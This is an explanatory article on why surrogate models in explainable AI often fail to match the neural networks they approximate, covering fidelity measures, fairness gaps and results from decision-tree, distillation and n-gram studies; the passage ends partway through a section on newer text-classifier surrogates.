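# Why surrogate models often fail to match the models they are meant to explain

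## What is a surrogate model, and what is it supposed to explain?

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex model, called the target, so that people can study the simple model instead. It is also known as a proxy model. Many targets are neural networks. The technique is part of explainable AI (XAI), the branch of machine learning research on making the behaviour of learned models understandable to people.

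Demand for an explanation usually comes from decisions that someone has to justify. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of a loan. A successful applicant will probably never ask how the model worked, but a refused one will want reasons. If the bank used a neural network, showing the applicant the network itself would not explain the refusal. The bank could instead show a three-line rule that gives nearly the same decisions. Whether that is an honest answer depends on how closely the rule's decisions match the network's overall, and on whether the two agree about this applicant.

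### Networks, trees and linear models

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might take income and debt as inputs, both in thousands of dollars, with weights 0.2 and −0.5 and a constant of 1. For an income of 50 and a debt of 10, the sum is 10 − 5 + 1 = 6, so the unit outputs 6. If the debt is 30 instead, the sum is −4 and the unit outputs 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of examples.

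The arithmetic in a neural network is fully known, but the network is still hard to understand. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) attributed this partly to the number of weights. Networks then had hundreds or thousands, and large language models now have billions. The effect of one input also often depends on the values of the others, and a concept that matters in the problem may be spread across many units, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

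Language models use a kind of network called a transformer, which handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position in the row, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which is its running internal state. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, with weighted sums and nonlinear functions like those just described. Both kinds of layer read the residual stream and add their results to it. The model uses the final values to compute a score for every possible next token.

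A linear model is a single weighted sum. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a patient whom a classifier has labelled as having flu. The weights for sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the weight for the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can understand this at a glance. A decision tree is a series of questions, and each path through them ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. Craven's thesis has a made-up tree for heart disease that starts with a resting ECG and then, depending on the result, moves to the patient's sex or to whether cholesterol is above 200.

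People call such models readable because they can work through a case by hand and see which inputs made the difference. This is true only of small models. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is visible.

A readable model is often the better choice from the start, but Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *CX-ToM* that such simple models typically perform worse than deep networks. Craven also cites several comparisons from around 1990 in which networks predicted better on some problems than the tree and rule learners then in use. A surrogate is meant to provide both accuracy and readability by keeping the network for predictions and adding a tree for people to read.

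### Fitting the surrogate

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, describe the elementary recipe, which comes to four steps:

1. Choose a large set of inputs.
2. Run the target on each of them and record its outputs.
3. Train a simple model to predict those outputs.
4. Read the simple model.

The third step differs from ordinary training because the simple model learns from the target's outputs, not from the true answers. If the network rejects a loan application from a customer who would have repaid, a good surrogate rejects it too.

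The first two steps leave a good deal of freedom, which Craven and Shavlik used in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree from a network's outputs. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, because every question divides the data further. TREPAN can create new inputs, drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, and run the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It stopped at 15 questions because, in some domains, a tree that closely matched the network would have to be very large.

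That limit on size is half of what the fitting has to achieve. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the whole task as a single expression to minimise:

L(g, h) + λR(g), over all g in G

Here h is the target, g is a candidate surrogate, and G is the family of models that count as readable, for instance all decision trees. L(g, h) measures how far the outputs of g and h disagree. R(g) is a penalty on complexity, such as the number of leaves in a tree or of nonzero weights in a linear model. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger λ favors simpler surrogates even if they disagree more with h.

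The mathematics does not determine λ. Renftle and colleagues observe that simpler surrogates generally match the target less well, so the best one depends on how its users weigh the match against the complexity. There is also no agreed measure of complexity, so it is hard to say whether a tree with ten leaves is simpler than a weighted sum of ten features. In her chapter on proxies in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Gesina Schwalbe also lists consistency as a requirement, which the formula leaves out. Separate training sessions should lead to the same explanation.

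### A loan model and a tree with three leaves

Suppose that a lender's network has two inputs, yearly income and existing debt, again in thousands of dollars. Incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, with applicants evenly spread over every combination. The network refuses everyone with an income below 40. Above that it approves applicants with debts below 20 and refuses the rest, with one exception: from an income of 90 upwards it approves the loan whatever the debt. (Only in a toy case could anyone state the target's behaviour so fully. Whoever fits the surrogate has just the outputs to go by.)

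The best tree with three leaves refuses applicants whose income is below 40. It approves the rest if their debt is below 20 and refuses them otherwise. This tree agrees with the network except when income is at least 90 and debt is at least 20. A tenth of applicants have an income that high, and three fifths of those have a debt that high, so the tree mispredicts the network's decision for 6% of applicants.

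Adding a fourth leaf would fix the error. Let L be the share of applicants on whom the tree and the network disagree, and let R be the number of leaves. The best trees of each size score as follows.

| Leaves | Disagreement L | Total with λ = 0.10 | Total with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With λ at 0.10, fitting selects the three-leaf tree over one that matches the network perfectly. The three-leaf tree disagrees with the network in one corner of the input space, so the explanation is false for some people even though the fitting worked correctly. An applicant who earns 95 and owes 30 would conclude from this tree that the debt rules out a loan, although the network would approve it.

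Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the target's on a stated set of inputs; here it is 94%. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true answers, in this case who actually repays. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the target.

Predicting defaults correctly, matching the network's outputs and matching its steps are easily confused. If high earners with large debts mostly default, the tree is more accurate than the network for those applicants, but it is a worse surrogate because its predictions differ from the network's. The tree also compares income with 40 before it uses debt, while the network may combine income and debt in every unit of its first layer. Even perfect agreement on every applicant would not show whether the two work alike.

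### Which question a surrogate answers

Much of the disappointment with surrogates comes from using them to answer the wrong questions. Renftle and colleagues list seven questions that a user might have about a spam filter, such as what spam really is, how training produced this filter and not another, or why the filter classifies an email differently than she would. They argue that current XAI methods address only one of the seven, how the filter tells spam from other mail, by representing the filter as a simple function of attributes that people understand. Such a function may not exist, or several may approximate the filter about equally well, in which case the fitting process provides no basis for choosing between them.

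The surrogate must also use "attributes that people understand". Even a short decision tree would be useless if its questions were about the numerical codes by which a network represents words. Images are harder still, because the network's inputs are the colour values of single pixels. Renftle and colleagues expect any surrogate built on pixels either to match the classifier badly or to be almost as complex as it is. One way round this is to give the surrogate a different description of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues use the presence or absence of a word, or of a patch of similar pixels, whatever features the target model itself uses. Some behaviour cannot be explained this way. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", for example, no list of patches can express the reason.

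### Three uses of the idea, and a relative

A global surrogate is meant to imitate the target on all its usual inputs. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), for example, the target is a network that assigns medical codes, and the surrogate is a linear model trained on the network's predictions for an entire dataset. The paper notes that if such a surrogate performs well enough, an expert might even prefer to use it instead of the network.

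A local surrogate is meant to imitate the target only near one input. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, describes its aim as recovering the rationale for the prediction at that point. In the loan case, a local surrogate for the applicant who earns 95 and owes 30 could correctly show that a little more or less debt makes no difference, but it would not be informative for an applicant who earns 60.

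Replacement models are a newer kind of surrogate that reuses part of the target model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic kept a language model's attention layers and replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, approximations in which only a few units are active at a time and many of those units correspond to something a person can name. They also built a local version for individual prompts. The interpretability company Goodfire explains in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* that this version corrects for the transcoders' errors, which preserves the original MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues state that identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms, so they test for mechanistic faithfulness by disturbing the internal state of both models and comparing what changes.

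Model compression is closely related to surrogate modelling, but its purpose is to save memory, energy and time. Engineers may prune a network, which means deleting weights or whole units, or distil it, which means training a smaller network on the outputs of the larger one. Distillation follows nearly the same recipe as building a surrogate, but its penalty R(g) is on what a computer must store and calculate rather than on what a person must take in. A distilled network can therefore match its original very well and be just as hard to read. Vidal and Ferry distinguish pruning from surrogate modelling by the family G, because pruning stays within the target's own kind of model, while a surrogate can come from another kind, chosen because people can interpret it.

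### From extracted rules to replacement models

The earliest work was called rule extraction. Craven describes a 1988 method by Saito and Nakano that searched for if-then rules that held true of a trained network. Each yes-or-no feature can be required, forbidden or left out of a rule, so n features give 3ⁿ candidate rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the length of the rules. Other researchers analysed networks unit by unit, assuming that each unit was in effect either on or off. TREPAN, in the mid-1990s, did not need this assumption because it used the network only to produce outputs, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it would work on other opaque models too. A 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made distillation well known. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, their local method, in 2016, but still considered it an unsolved problem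 to build a readable surrogate faithful to the whole of a complex model. In 2018, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton used distillation for explanation by distilling a network into a kind of decision tree. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) reports that approximating a full model works for smaller models, but that proxies that are both accurate and interpretable become increasingly difficult to produce as models grow, and that this led researchers to explain parts of models instead. Work on transcoders by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues in 2024 prepared the way for replacement models, which put such parts back together into a model that runs.

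## How is fidelity measured, and what can a high score hide?

The three-leaf loan tree agreed with its network on 94% of applicants. That figure measures agreement on decisions, but a lender's network would usually compute a probability for each applicant and approve those above a threshold. A surrogate can match the decisions but not the probabilities, or the reverse. Researchers therefore use several measures of fidelity, which can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders.

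### Five measures

Suppose a network approves applicants whose predicted probability is at least 0.5. Surrogate A halves every probability the network gives. Surrogate B gets the probabilities badly wrong but keeps each one on the same side of the threshold as the network does.

| Applicant | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
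| 3 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In the formulas below, h is the target's output, g is the surrogate's, and h̄ is the mean of the target's outputs. For KL divergence, h_c and g_c are the probabilities the target and surrogate give to class c. For rank correlation, C is the number of pairs of inputs that both models put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders.

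| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | share of inputs with the same label | 50% | 100% |
| Mean squared difference | mean of (g − h)² | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| R² | 1 − Σ(g − h)² / Σ(h − h̄)² | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| KL divergence | mean of Σ h_c log(h_c / g_c) | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | (C − D) / (C + D) | 1 | 0.33 |

Surrogate A does better on four of the five, yet it refuses all four applicants.

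Label agreement ignores confidence. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. Mean squared difference keeps the probabilities but ignores the threshold, so a surrogate output of 0.49 against a target output of 0.51 adds only 0.0004 to the error, even though the two models give the applicant opposite decisions.

For probabilities, the squared difference can be interpreted using the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. The penalty for a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability were the network's h, the network's forecast would have an expected penalty of h(1 − h), and the surrogate's forecast g would have an expected penalty of h(1 − h) + (g − h)². The squared difference is therefore the expected extra penalty for forecasting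 with the surrogate instead of the network, assuming the network is right. Burger adds that the calculation does not check this assumption.

R² divides the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the target's outputs by the variance of the target's outputs, then subtracts the result from 1. A value of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no better than always giving the target's mean output, and a negative value means worse than that. This makes scores comparable across units, but it hides the size of the error. If a surrogate is typically $10,000 away from a network's house valuations, and those valuations have a standard deviation of $50,000, R² is 0.96. In a single neighbourhood where the standard deviation is $12,500, the same error gives an R² of 0.36.

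KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares whole lists of probabilities, which suits language models because they give a probability to every possible next token. It doesn't account for what the classes mean, so misplaced probability is penalised equally on a near-synonym and an unrelated word if the target rated the two words equally. It also depends on the order of the models. For applicant 4 and surrogate B it is 0.23, but swapping the two models gives 0.31. It becomes infinite when the surrogate gives zero probability to an outcome to which the target gives a nonzero probability. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which summarises many local surrogates by a few of them, uses the squared Hellinger distance, a numerically more stable measure that stays between 0 and 1. The same paper uses "fidelity" for the average loss, so a lower fidelity is better there. Readers have to check whether higher or lower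 is better before comparing papers.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the outputs, so surrogate A gets a perfect score. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose this measure deliberately in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their surrogates predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, and they argue that if the order is always right, some one-to-one function converts the surrogate's probabilities into the network's. If the surrogate's probabilities are all half the network's, for example, doubling them recovers the network's. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation they used, handles only one number per input, so they applied it to the probabilities for the correct class and separately counted how often both models made the same mistake. They reject test accuracy, which earlier work had used, as a measure of fidelity. Two yes-or-no classifiers can each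 be right on 90 of 100 cases and still disagree on 20.

All five measures depend on the evaluation distribution, meaning the inputs over which the score is computed and how often each occurs.

### A constant can score 95%

If a target predicts "no" for 95% of inputs, a surrogate that always predicts "no" has 95% label agreement but explains nothing. Such imbalance is common because fraud, disease and loan default are rare.

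The remedy is to compare the surrogate with a stated alternative. Burger borrows the idea from weather forecasting, where a skill score expresses the improvement over a reference forecast, and defines Target-Model Skill as

1 − D(g, h) / D(r, h)

Here D is the mean squared difference and r is a reference predictor, tested against the same target on the same inputs. A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the target, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference was better. With labels coded as 0 and 1, D is the share of inputs on which two models disagree. For the target that outputs "no" 95% of the time, a surrogate with 94% agreement has a skill of 1 − 0.06/0.05 = −0.2 relative to a constant "no". The loan tree also has 94% agreement, but a reference that refuses everyone would disagree with the tree's target network on 30% of applicants, so the tree's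 skill is 1 − 0.06/0.30 = 0.8.

Skill depends on the choice of reference as much as on the surrogate. The three-leaf tree has a skill of only 0.7 relative to the best two-leaf tree, which disagrees with the network on 20% of applicants. R² is the special case in which the reference is the target's mean output, a weak baseline. Researchers use a similar ratio to score sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal state with a few active units.

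Another remedy, balanced fidelity, is to compute label agreement separately for the inputs the target accepts and those it rejects, then average the two. A surrogate that gives every input the same label then scores 50% instead of 95%. Balanced fidelity is still an average, so a high score can hide groups of inputs on which the surrogate often disagrees with the target.

### Small regions disappear in the average

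If the inputs fall into separate regions, the total error is the weighted sum of the regional errors, and each weight is the share of inputs in that region. An error of 0.01 on 95% of inputs and 0.30 on the other 5% gives

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245

The total looks excellent, but the error for inputs in the small region is twelve times as large. The loan tree is an extreme case because all of its 6% disagreement falls on high earners with large debts, and it is wrong about every one of them. Burger found a milder version of this in local surrogates, which fitted worst near the inputs they were meant to explain.

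*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, shows how much a good average can hide. It was used to explain a vision transformer, a transformer that takes patches of an image as input, by modelling its yes-or-no decision about one class at a time, such as "beagle" or "school bus". The surrogate's only input is a map of recurring parts of the image. Its balanced fidelity averaged 98.9% over twenty randomly drawn classes.

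Most of the images that the classifier rejected in this test had nothing to do with the class. For each class, Tredowicz and colleagues then tried images from the five most similar classes, judged by the weights in the classifier's last layer. The classifier accepted 1.4% of those images, and the surrogate accepted about a third. For beagles, the surrogate accepted two thirds, classifying bassets, foxhounds and other breeds as beagles. Balanced fidelity against these similar classes averaged 82.1%. Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that when the surrogate accepts such an image, its explanation describes its own error and not the classifier's decision.

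Their results also suggest why this matters more than the share of inputs would imply. This surrogate was weakest on near misses, which are the cases people ask about, as a narrowly refused loan applicant would. People seldom ask about clear rejections. Agreement was nearly perfect on images that the classifier rejected by a wide margin but fell to between 51% and 80% on those it came close to accepting, though only 18 images were that close.

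Balancing also distorts the score, because it gives the rare class half the weight. Tredowicz and colleagues calculate that if one image in a thousand were a beagle, the same error rates that produce 99% balanced fidelity would mean that the classifier agreed with only 9% of the surrogate's "beagle" labels.

### Fidelity can differ between groups of people

Uneven fidelity becomes a question of fairness when the regions are groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how fidelity differed between groups on four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) on each dataset. They explained both models with two local methods, LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. They also used two global surrogates,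 a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. None of the explanation methods was given people's group membership.

The table shows, in percentage points, how far label agreement for the worst-served group fell below the average when the target was a neural network.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
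| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps are large for the bar exam, moderate for LIME on income, and about one point or less elsewhere. LIME's average fidelity was above 85% in every case, including the one with the 21-point shortfall, so a high average does not rule out poor explanations for some group.

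The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must make up about two thirds of the sample. The size of a gap also depends on the measure. For a tree that imitated the logistic regression on intensive-care deaths, label agreement differed between the sexes by 1.2 points, but AUROC differed by 8.1. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen case that the target accepts above one that the target rejects.

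Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how a surrogate's errors affect a fairness audit. Suppose an inspector uses a surrogate to check whether a bank's model approves men and women at equal rates. The difference in approval rates that the inspector measures equals the true difference plus the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, where an error is the surrogate's output minus the target's. If the surrogate overstates the approval rate for women by 5 percentage points and gets the rate for men right, a target that favors men by 5 points will look fair. Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged, so a surrogate that is wrong about many individuals can still give the correct difference between groups.

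Attempts to close the gaps had mixed success. Extra training on the cases that LIME's linear models initially got wrong helped on three of the four datasets. Training the tree on equal numbers from each group made little difference on most datasets. Local surrogates that used fewer features had larger gaps, so simplifying an explanation may also make it less fair. Making the target fairer reduced the tree's gap in label agreement on the bar exam from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in AUROC stayed about as large (5.8 points before and 7.0 after).

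Later work has looked for causes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an account from medical prediction in which minority groups have few and varied training examples, so linear approximations of the model are less stable for them. The patients most exposed to discriminatory predictions would then also get the least reliable explanations. This cannot be the only cause, because the larger group fared worse in the income data. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) removes such differences between populations by testing on pairs of sentences that are identical except for words like "she" and "he".

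### Matching a network and losing its advantage

People often take high fidelity as evidence that a surrogate has captured what makes the network good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, tested this with the simplest surrogate, a linear model. The paper's linearity score is the R² between a network's outputs and those of the linear model that best imitates it. This score describes the function the network has learned, which may be close to linear even if the data are not.

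Eshbaugh used four prediction tasks: an artificial curve (y = x sin x, plus noise), medical insurance costs, concrete strength, and California house values. For each, Eshbaugh trained a small neural network on the data, a linear surrogate on the network's outputs, and an ordinary linear regression directly on the data. The first three columns of numbers give R² against the true values, and the last gives R² against the network's outputs.

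| Task | Linear regression | Network | Surrogate | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| House values | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

(One passage in the paper gives 0.67 for the insurance surrogate, but both of its results tables have 0.78.)

The insurance surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, but it predicts actual costs no better than a linear regression trained without the network. The same happens with concrete and houses, where the surrogates do slightly worse than the regressions. Eshbaugh infers that the network is more accurate because of the small share of its output variance that a linear model misses.

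That is correct, but less surprising than it sounds, because linear regression already finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data. No linear surrogate could beat it on that data, however well it imitated the network. The size of the loss is also about what you would expect from the linearity score. If the network's remaining errors are unrelated to either model's predictions, the surrogate's R² on the true values should equal the network's R² multiplied by the linearity score. The products are 0.80 for insurance, 0.57 for concrete and 0.55 for houses, and the measured values are 0.78, 0.58 and 0.57.

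The R² of 0.92 is misleading because it measures improvement over a constant, and any linear model could have achieved most of that improvement. Measured against the ordinary linear regression, the surrogate's improvement would probably be close to zero.

In a follow-up, *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2026) used the California data to test whether fidelity remains informative when the inputs change. Training used only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, while testing covered both that range and the bottom and top 10%. The typical errors (root mean squared errors) in predicting house values were as follows.

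| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.65 | $52,000 | $72,000 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.29 | $55,000 | $68,000 |
| Top 10% | 0.68 | $93,000 | $84,000 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle and high incomes, but the network was clearly more accurate for middle incomes and the surrogate for high incomes. For low incomes, fidelity was less than half as high, yet the surrogate trailed the network by less than it did for middle incomes. This is only one dataset and one kind of surrogate, but it shows that a fidelity score does not determine which of two models predicts better.

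Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, not how accurately it predicts outcomes, so Eshbaugh's results don't reveal a fault in the measure. They count against assuming that a surrogate that matches the network closely also shows why the network does well. This matters to the insurance company because its only reason to prefer the network to a linear regression is the extra accuracy, and the surrogate leaves out the behaviour that produces it.

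## How closely have simple models matched whole neural networks?

Results for global surrogates range from decision trees of about ten questions, which agreed with a small network on 96% of cases, to a word-counting rule that predicted fewer than half of a language model's choices. One plausible pattern is that surrogates do well on small tables of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and badly on images and open-ended text. The studies below support part of this pattern.

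### Early trees for small networks

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN, their tree-growing algorithm, on four tasks. Two involved finding parts of DNA sequences, either promoters (where the copying of a gene begins) or regions that code for proteins. The other two were diagnosing heart disease and classifying members of Congress by their votes. The datasets had 13 to 64 features, and the networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units.

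TREPAN always extends the leaf with the most fidelity to gain. It scores each leaf by

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A leaf with a reach of 30% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.03, so it comes before a leaf with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 60%, which scores 0.02.

At the chosen leaf, TREPAN generates random inputs that fit every answer on the path to that leaf, and picks the question that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to expand the question into the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which can replace several ordinary questions. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once further queries make it very likely that the network assigns the same class to nearly all inputs there.

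The table gives average results on test cases. Craven and Shavlik trained the ordinary tree on the true answers with C4.5, a standard learning algorithm at the time.

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
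| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These scores are good for such small trees. On protein coding, the ordinary tree was less accurate even with 155 questions, though each question was shorter.

It is harder to say how much of the fidelity came from imitating the network, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. On the heart-disease task, the ordinary tree and the network differed in accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, so they must have disagreed on at least 13.5% of cases. The ordinary tree could therefore have matched the network on at most 86.5% of cases, so TREPAN's 94.1% fidelity must come partly from imitating the network. On the other three tasks, the same calculation doesn't show whether imitation helped, because the ordinary tree could have matched the network more often than TREPAN's tree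 did. TREPAN's promoter tree matched the true answers more often than it matched the network.

### A tree for images

The best-known attempt with images came two decades later, in Frosst and Hinton's *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). They started from a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.21% accuracy. A single pixel gives little information about which digit an image shows, so each question in their tree uses a weighted sum of all the pixels. The tree is "soft" because this sum sets a probability of going right or left. Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton trained all the questions together, on a mixture of the network's predictions and the true labels.

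A decision tree eight questions deep reached 96.76% accuracy when trained to imitate a neural network, against 94.45% when trained on the true labels alone. Imitation thus closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. It was also large, with about 200,000 weights, because each of its 255 questions had a weight for each of the 784 pixels in an image.

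Frosst and Hinton report the accuracy of both models but not fidelity, which is how often the two agree. The accuracies imply that both models were right on at least 96.0% of the images and exactly one was right on at least 2.4%, so they agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6%.

Their results were much worse on the Letter dataset, a table of simple numerical measurements of printed capital letters. A group of networks reached 95.9% accuracy and a distilled tree nine questions deep reached 81.0%, so the tree and the group must have agreed on between 77% and 85% of the letters.

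### An identical network can fail to match

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ruled out the obvious explanation for a surrogate's low fidelity, its small size, by training "student" networks with exactly the same architecture as their targets. Each student could have matched its target on every input by having the same weights.

On handwritten digits, the students reached over 99% agreement with their targets when trained on hundreds of thousands of images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 20-layer student agreed with its target on only about 77% of test images. A 56-layer student stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 artificial images added to its training data.

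Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the low fidelity. When the student was trained to match a group of networks, doubling its depth raised fidelity by only two or three percentage points. Another network design did no better. Fidelity was also low on a much larger photograph collection and on judging whether film reviews were positive. More varied training images helped a little, but the best student of a five-network group reached only 86% fidelity.

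The main problem turned out to be optimisation, the process of adjusting the weights. The students did not match their targets even on the images used to train them. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the 20-layer student agreed with its target on 79% of these images, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. Stanton and colleagues next started students from a blend of weights:

λ × (target's weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

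Training ended in a poor match when λ was 0.25 or below, but in nearly 100% agreement when λ was 0.375. Training moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so the end point depends on the starting point. When the student started far from the target, it reached a different and worse solution. Starting it from the same random weights the target had started from did not help.

A surrogate with low fidelity may therefore not be the best one of its kind and size. This is also true of trees, since Vidal and Ferry note that the usual method of growing a tree one question at a time is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best tree. For small problems, exact solvers can find the best tree, which can then be compared with the heuristic's. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes another method, which uses the network's internal state to find a tree efficiently,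 assuming the network already encodes the tree's paths in a simple form.

The student models in these experiments were as complex as their targets, so the results don't show how much of a small tree's error comes from poor optimisation and how much from its size. Poor optimisation may explain little of the error in a ten-question tree.

Stanton and colleagues also ran a control useful for judging any fidelity score. They trained students to imitate one target and measured how well those students agreed with another. The agreement was often nearly as high as for students trained on the second target, and much of it came from the student and the target having learned the same task.

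Later work has not removed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained identical students on smaller datasets, and their agreement also never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared language models' written reasoning. Distillation made a student's reasoning more like the target's than ordinary training did, but the resemblance remained low and was only weakly related to the student's performance.

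### Predicting a language model from word counts

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to predict a transformer's next token from counts of short token sequences, known as n-grams. If the text so far ends in "the tired dog", one rule counts which tokens follow those three in the training data. Another rule leaves out "tired", and a third accepts any token in its place. Applying these choices to the last seven tokens gives a few hundred rules.

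Nguyen tested the rules on a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The best rule's top prediction matched the transformer's for 79% of tokens. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each token after seeing the transformer's output, so these percentages can't be compared with a surrogate's fidelity. Someone trying to predict the output would not know which rule to use. Nguyen makes this point too, and calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations.

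The paper also tests a single fixed procedure, which uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. It matched the transformer's top token 56.7% of the time on the stories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. This is the fairer measure of how well n-grams can stand in for the model. On Wikipedia, going from three tokens of context to seven improved the match by only one percentage point. The procedure takes one sentence to state, but the surrogate is still large because it needs counts from 480 million tokens of stories or 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

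Nguyen did not expect rules of this kind to account for the abilities of leading models, such as writing a long rhyming poem on request. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) later trained transformers to learn n-gram models. When the next-token probabilities were arbitrary, the transformers estimated them less well than simple counting did. So a transformer can depart from n-gram statistics even when its training data has no other patterns to learn.

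### Newer surrogates for tables and text classifiers

Some recent methods use several simple models instead of one. *ExplainReduce* typically starts with 500 local models, each fitted around one data point, and keeps about five. It chooses them one at a time, adding the model that most improves the overall match with the target. To measure that match, it uses the best-fitting kept model for each data point. A new input gets the model assigned to the most similar training point.

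On many of the twelve tabular datasets, five local models matched the target about as well as the full set did. Most of the local models were therefore redundant there, but even the full set matched the target imperfectly. Only four of the targets were neural networks. One of these predicted income, and a single linear model matched it better on new cases than the full set of local models did. However, that linear model was acceptably close for only about 60% of data points, and the local models covered more.

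Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, built surrogates for language models that classify text. Their method, ProtoSurE, splits a text into sentences and compares each one with learned prototypes, which it shows to the user as typical sentences from the training data. In a hotel review, "the room was spotless" might resemble a prototype about cleanliness that counts towards a positive label. The surrogate adds up these contributions to make its prediction.

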